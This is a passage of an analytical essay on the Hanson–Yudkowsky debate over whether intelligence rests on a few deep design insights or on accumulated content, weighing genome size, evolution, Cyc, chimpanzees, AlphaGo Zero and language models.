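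Hallquist was working from the transcript that lacks the negation, so he took Yudkowsky to be saying that something so simple and so powerful must contain a thousand deep insights. Part of his criticism is aimed at that claim. In *Neuroscience basics for LessWrongians*, he imagined programmers trying to shrink Windows and suggested that they would end up reusing code in ways that worked only for their own program and taught them nothing about building a more powerful one. A commenter disagreed, citing a project to fit an operating system and the usual office programs into about 20,000 lines, where the search for compact code had made the system more flexible. If Hallquist was right about shrinking, though, a small brain may contain fewer deep insights than its power suggests, which is closer to what Yudkowsky actually believed.

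The evidence from specialised regions counts against Yudkowsky's real position, since fifty-two areas with fifty-two separate designs would be a lot to discover. One possible answer is that the regions share a learning method but differ in their settings. *My computational framework for the brain* gives the example of a brain that has seen A and B followed by C. The number of repetitions it should need before expecting C depends on how regular that part of the world is, and presumably differs between vision and movement. The genome would then supply these settings and a rough diagram of which regions connect.

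The settings and wiring diagram for the cortex's fifty-two areas would not take much space. A hundred settings per area, at ten bits each, come to 6.5 kilobytes. At ten bits for each of the 2,652 possible one-way links between areas, the diagram would take about 3.3 kilobytes. These figures are only illustrative, but they show that the cortex could have many specialised regions without relying on many principles. The size of the genome doesn't settle whether the cortex really works this way, which is a question for neuroscience.

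### A short program can be hard to find

Even a very short design can be practically impossible to find. A secret string of 100 bits fits in 13 bytes, but there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible strings (about 1.3 × 10³⁰). If the only answer to each guess is "right" or "wrong", a machine that makes a billion guesses a second needs about 20 trillion years on average, more than a thousand times the age of the universe. Being clever doesn't help, because a wrong guess gives no hint about where to look next.

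Now suppose that the machine is told how many bits of each guess are correct. It can start with any string, change one bit at a time and keep each change that raises the score, which takes at most 101 guesses. The string is equally short in both cases, so its length doesn't explain why one search is harder. The difficulty depends on whether a partly correct guess scores higher than a wrong one.

Yudkowsky makes a separate argument in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) that answers much of this objection. He thinks it very unlikely that human intelligence was easy for natural selection to produce but would be hard for engineers. Selection found the design without foresight, by keeping small changes that happened to help. Many partial solutions on the way to the human brain must therefore have been useful, and engineers, who can plan ahead, should do at least as well on the same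 path.

He uses two standard results to show how slow selection is. A new mutation that raises fitness by a fraction s has only about a 2s chance of spreading through the population, and spreading takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations, where N is the population size. For a 3% advantage among 500,000 individuals, that is 2 × 13.1 ÷ 0.03, or about 875 generations, and the mutation has a 94% chance of dying out first. Engineers can adopt a better part much faster. They can also imagine a finished machine, which lets them reach designs such as the freely rotating wheel that selection almost never finds, because every intermediate form must be useful for selection to reach them.

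Evolution has a long head start, and Yudkowsky claims only that engineers face an easier path, which doesn't mean they will finish soon. He expects the last part of the path to be short because humans and chimpanzees share most of their neural architecture. Anyone who could build the brain of an earlier hominid would already have a cortex, a cerebellum and a limbic system, and he compares what remains to the icing on a cake.

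The figure of 875 generations makes evolution look weaker than it was, because it describes one gene while many others were spreading at the same time. Yudkowsky acknowledges this, but adds that a gene that is useful only alongside another cannot spread by selection until the other is common. Selection also had a huge number of trials. Half a million individuals in each of the roughly 250,000 generations since the split from chimpanzees make 125 billion lives, each testing a complete brain in the real world, an experiment no laboratory could run with people. Engineers also don't always outperform evolution. Yudkowsky notes that in 2013 they had not yet built a machine that fully reproduces itself, which evolution produced very early. His bound is plausible as a general rule, but it has exceptions.

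The argument also gives little evidence about the number of insights needed. Natural selection reached the design without understanding it, which shows that a search can find the design but not how many ideas people would need to understand it.

Another reason for doubt is that intelligence may be extraordinarily unlikely to evolve. If so, our own history would make it look much easier to evolve than it was, because observers exist only on planets where it did evolve.

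Yudkowsky answers by imagining people who try to pick five locks in five hours, when each lock takes longer than that on average. A few get lucky and open all five. For them, a lock that normally takes a hundred hours took no longer, on average, than one that normally takes ten. The very hard steps in our own past should likewise be spread across all of it, with long gaps between them. He concludes that the few million years from early hominids to modern humans are too short to have contained such a step, and that one is improbable in the roughly fifty million years since our ancestors were about as clever as mice. A hard step could still lie further back, perhaps between spiders and lizards.

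He doubts that even this would stop engineers for good. If evolution needed 10¹⁰⁰ tries and eventually succeeded, he writes, the problem "still can't be that hard in an absolute sense". The 100-bit string shows why that claim is too strong. Engineers can beat a long blind search only if the problem has some structure that they can see and selection could not use, as the wheel does. If it has none, they can still try his other suggestion, to take a mouse apart and copy it, but they would then have to understand the tangled code that Hanson warned about.

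## Does a mind's power come from its design or from what it learns?

Hanson's main reply to Yudkowsky, which did not depend on the genome, was that most of a mind's power lies in its content, meaning what it knows and can do. Even if the brain's design is short and somebody finds it, a machine with that design would start out knowing almost nothing. If Hanson was right, a team could have all ten of Yudkowsky's missing insights and still be far behind the rest of the world.

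In the 2011 debate, Hanson asked the audience to imagine someone clearing a site in the desert for a city with better roads, subways and pipes than New York has. He predicted that few people would move there, because a city's value comes from all the people in it and the specific things they do. He had used the comparison in a 2010 post, reprinted in his book with Yudkowsky. There he wrote that nobody has a deep theory of why New York works and that its parts depend on each other so intricately that it improves best by small steps, and he expected the same of minds.

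The analogy has a weak point. People live in New York because other people live there, so an empty city can't compete no matter how good its layout is. A new mind doesn't have this problem, because it can copy knowledge without taking it away from anyone.

His evidence from the history of innovation is better. He said that economists trace most of the value of innovation to many small improvements, and that inventions with a wide scope are rare and usually need many smaller ones to support them. Intelligence covers every mental task, so he expected it to need a great many smaller innovations. He also passed on lore from older AI researchers, who tended to find that each new architecture rearranged earlier ones. This evidence is a reason to expect intelligence to need many pieces, but it can't rule out an exception, and Yudkowsky thought human intelligence was one.

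### Eurisko and Cyc

Hanson also cited Eurisko, a program with a simple, elegant structure that could modify itself, which Douglas Lenat wrote in the 1980s. Yudkowsky had suggested that it might still be the most sophisticated self-improving AI anyone had built, but its improvement slowed and then stopped. Lenat decided that it had stalled because it knew too little. He moved on to Cyc, a database of common-sense facts that his staff entered by hand, hoping it would eventually know enough to ask questions, read and learn for itself. He and his colleague R. V. Guha wrote in 1993 that work on architecture could go only so far, and that someone would have to "bite the Content bullet".

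Yudkowsky thought Cyc knew almost nothing. He proposed replacing every English name in a program with a random symbol to see what the program could still do. The chess computer Deep Blue would play just as well. Cyc might keep the number four and some simple logic, but he thought the rest of its knowledge was fake. Hanson answered that the test was unfair to anything that works through language, since a person whose words all turned into random symbols couldn't hold a conversation either.

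By 2011 Cyc had still not taken off, and Yudkowsky said that Lenat's theory had been "incrementally more and more falsified". Hanson conceded that Cyc did not learn fast, but suggested that it might need more content or that Lenat had chosen the wrong content or format.

Yudkowsky was right about Cyc, and today's leading AI systems do not need it. But Cyc's failure is mainly evidence against typing facts in by hand. Language models hold far more facts than Cyc does, and they learned them from text.

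Language models also complicate Yudkowsky's test. A model receives text as arbitrary code numbers, one for each word or piece of a word. It would learn just as well if someone shuffled the numbers before training, but shuffling them afterwards would make it produce nonsense, like the speaker in Hanson's reply. A system can evidently get working knowledge from symbols alone if it sees enough of them in use.

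### The chimpanzee argument

Yudkowsky's best evidence that a mind's power comes from its design was the gap in ability between people and chimpanzees. Brain scans show almost the same areas in both species. By his figures, the human brain is three times as large as expected for a primate of our body size, and the prefrontal cortex six times. The two lines also split so recently that the human one has probably gained less than a megabyte of design information since. Yet chimpanzees play almost no part in science or the economy. They have skills we lack, such as drawing ants out of a nest with a branch, but their knowledge doesn't put them ahead of us in any science. He concluded that a small change in design had outweighed millions of years of accumulated content.

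Hanson agreed that something had changed, but thought it was the ability to pass on culture. Language let people store discoveries in each other instead of in their genes, and free hands and wider ranges gave them more use for what they learned. Chimpanzees have some culture too, but Hanson argued that culture brings only minor benefits until it has enough support, after which it keeps building on itself. A small difference between two species could then produce an enormous gap without any great advance in how brains think. He added that chimpanzees are clever enough for many simple jobs, and that people don't employ them because, like most animals, they won't take orders.

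Yudkowsky replied with the example of Kanzi, a bonobo (Yudkowsky called him a chimpanzee) who grew up among people and picked up human skills by watching his mother's lessons. Kanzi learned a remarkable amount but did not become a scientist. This is a good answer to the point about taking orders, because Kanzi was surrounded by human culture and absorbed only a little of it. Whatever lets a child absorb the rest must be part of the child's design.

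A mind's design isn't necessarily powerful on its own. People with much the same brains as ours lived for tens of thousands of years without writing or metal. Hanson imagined a group of people with somewhat better brains than ours living alone in a forest, and thought we would still outcompete them because we have a civilisation to draw on. An ape with a library and a human without one both achieve little by modern standards. Our power depends on both design and learning, so asking how much of it comes from design is a bit like asking how much of a rectangle's area comes from its width.

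A brain three times as large may also learn more without any new principle. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson said that examples of single, large innovations that greatly improved a system's performance could change his view of intelligence. Evidence of important architectural differences between human and other primate brains would especially influence him.

### AlphaGo Zero

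The board game Go provided an early test. The first versions of AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, began by studying thousands of human games. *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017) described a version that learned only by playing against itself, starting from random moves. A neural network suggested moves and estimated who would win, and a search program used both to look ahead and choose better moves. The network then learned to predict those moves and the winners of the games, which made the next round of search stronger. After three days, the program beat the version that had defeated Lee Sedol, winner of eighteen world titles, by 100 games to 0. It was also simpler than earlier versions, with one network instead of two and no hand-made features.

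Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, took AlphaGo Zero's success as evidence against Hanson. The program had discarded centuries of human knowledge about Go and played better without it. One laboratory had pulled ahead with a simple design, whereas Hanson's view implied that it would need components from many specialised firms. In about two years, Go programs had gone from much weaker than professionals to much stronger. Yudkowsky admitted that he would not have predicted such fast progress and had lost money betting against it. He granted that Go is a closed game that a program can practise alone, but people had the same closed game and took centuries to learn to play it.

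Hanson replied that he had never denied the power of simple tools at narrow tasks. Software has long sorted lists better than people can, and linear regression uses simple mathematics to make superhuman predictions. He saw AlphaGo Zero as another such tool. Most software that does something broad combines many tools in complicated ways, and he expected general AI to do the same. He said the best evidence would be the complexity of the strongest broad systems, even those well short of human level.

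AlphaGo Zero still relied on a great deal of learned knowledge about Go, all of which it produced itself. According to *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017), it used no human knowledge beyond the rules, but those rules let a computer play millions of games and determine for certain who won each one. Nobody has rules like that for medicine or for running a company. Even for the video game StarCraft II, DeepMind first trained AlphaStar on human games.

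### Short programs and large models

Language models are much closer to the broad systems Hanson had in mind. In late 2026 the strongest ones write software, prove new mathematical theorems and answer questions on almost any subject. Their central component is a transformer, a type of neural network that Google researchers introduced in 2017. It learns to predict the next piece of a text, and further training turns it into an assistant.

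The program that trains such a network can be very short. AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's nanoGPT can train a model like the smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-2 with about 600 lines of code, or 24 kilobytes at forty characters a line. The model has 124 million weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and they fill about 250 megabytes at two bytes each. A larger model hardly needs a longer program, because the number of layers and their width are settings.

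| Item | Approximate size |
|---|---|
| Minimal training program | 24 kilobytes |
| Inherited design of the human brain | one to several tens of megabytes |
| Human genome | 750 megabytes |
| One trillion weights | 2 terabytes |
| Synapses of a human brain, on a conservative estimate | 12.5 terabytes |

nanoGPT relies on large software libraries, much as DNA relies on the egg cell. These libraries mostly do general work such as multiplying tables of numbers, though they now include ready-made parts for neural networks. The code for a leading model is much longer than nanoGPT because it has to prepare the data and spread the work over thousands of chips. Still, the central learning method fits in a few pages, which is roughly what one would expect from Yudkowsky's view of intelligence.

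A language model's weights correspond to what a brain has learned. They start as random numbers, and training changes them much as experience changes synapses. A trillion weights take up about 2,700 times as much space as the raw genome, but this doesn't mean that the model has a more complicated design than a brain. The training program is closer to the genome, because it sets the network's general form and how it learns before any learning takes place. The match is imperfect because a genome also contains instincts, which evolution built up over earlier generations. A language model starts with none, so its training has to supply some of what an animal inherits as well as what it learns from experience.

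AlphaGo Zero and a language model differ in the Kolmogorov complexity of what they know, which is the length of its shortest description. Someone with AlphaGo Zero's training software, the rules of Go and the seed for its random numbers could in principle rerun the training and get the same weights. Because AlphaGo Zero's knowledge came from computation on those items, the shortest description of everything it knows is no longer than they are, however large the network is.

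Reproducing a language model also requires its training text, which runs to trillions of words. A person reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would get through about three billion words in seventy years. The same program trained on random letters would learn nothing useful. Most of the model's knowledge of the world came from the people who wrote the text, which fits Hanson's view.

Yudkowsky foresaw part of this in 2011, when he described an AI that would rapidly absorb a lot of information from the Internet. Language models do learn from Internet text, but they need far more text than a person does, so their success is poor evidence for a superior learning method. Hanson had praised a project that added knowledge piece by piece, but a language model uses one method to learn chemistry, law and poetry, with no separate module for each.

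### Few ideas or many

In 2021 Yudkowsky said that events had gone further in his direction than he had argued. He had not expected such simple architectures to generalise so widely, or to improve so fast with more computing power. He now thought that an AI might reach interesting levels of ability, even somewhat above human, before it began to improve itself. But he considered the language model GPT-3 a shallow thinker and did not believe that a much larger version would match a human.

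The printed debate only partly supports his claim of success. He argued there that a machine could not do biology research about as well as people unless its mind could also learn many other jobs. This predicts a mind with broad abilities, but a complicated design could have those too. His low count of missing insights only loosely suggests a simple design, since something can rely on a few principles and still have a great many parts, as a rocket does.

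Yudkowsky was wrong about computing power. In 2008 he guessed that a mind about as clever as a human's could run on a desktop computer of the time, or perhaps even one from 1996. Such a program might exist, since short programs can be very hard to find, but progress came from using more computing power. Hanson wrote in 2011 that most successes in AI come when hardware becomes cheap enough to run old methods more vigorously. A year later, AlexNet set off the deep learning boom. Its makers used graphics chips to train a much larger neural network in about a week than they could have otherwise. For years afterwards, the computing power used in AI training doubled roughly every six months.

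Most language models combine gradient descent and neural networks, which are much older than the 2011 debate, with perhaps half a dozen later ideas. These include attention, which lets a network draw on any earlier part of a text; residual connections, which carry signals past some of the layers; and better ways to keep training stable. The total is not far from Yudkowsky's ten. But these later ideas are engineering devices, found partly by trial and error, and do not much resemble Pearl's account of causality. Nobody can fully explain why they work so well together.

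A short list also leaves out much of the work. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in 2023 that GPT-4 improved on GPT-3 through many small changes. People who favour the simple view reply that the first system to reach a new level is usually full of clumsy fixes, which later versions drop. That may well be true, and nanoGPT is a good example of a tidy later version. But because nanoGPT is a tidied version, its length is a poor guide to how many ideas researchers had to try before they knew which to keep.

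We also can't neatly divide the credit between ideas and hardware, because the transformer's advantage over earlier recurrent networks, which read a text one piece at a time, grows with computing power. Having the transformer design in 2008 would have given researchers a reason to buy more chips, and having later chips might have helped them find the design sooner.

Hanson better predicted how ideas would spread. Yudkowsky had expected AI projects to have trouble using each other's improvements because their architectures differed so much. Hanson thought the field would settle on a common design, as other industries do. The field largely settled on the transformer, and a published improvement to it can now help almost everyone. Rivals can also copy a design that is simple enough for one small team to find.

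Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain for AI safety research, defended a version of Yudkowsky's view in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). He believes that intelligence has a fairly simple core and that language models lack it. He thinks they get most of their ability by imitating what people wrote, whereas people invented language, science and industry with nothing to imitate. He takes the human cortex as proof that some learning method can do this, and expects a machine using that method to need far less computing power than today's models.

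His example fits Hanson's account too, because a very large number of people developed science and industry over many generations, each building on the last. Newer language models also weaken the contrast between imitation and invention. Developers now train them on math and programming problems whose answers a computer can check, and the models find solutions that no text contained. AlphaGo Zero learned in a similar way, except that it started from random moves instead of human writing. Byrnes could still be right that a better method exists, but nobody has yet built a machine that becomes as broadly capable as a person from as little experience.
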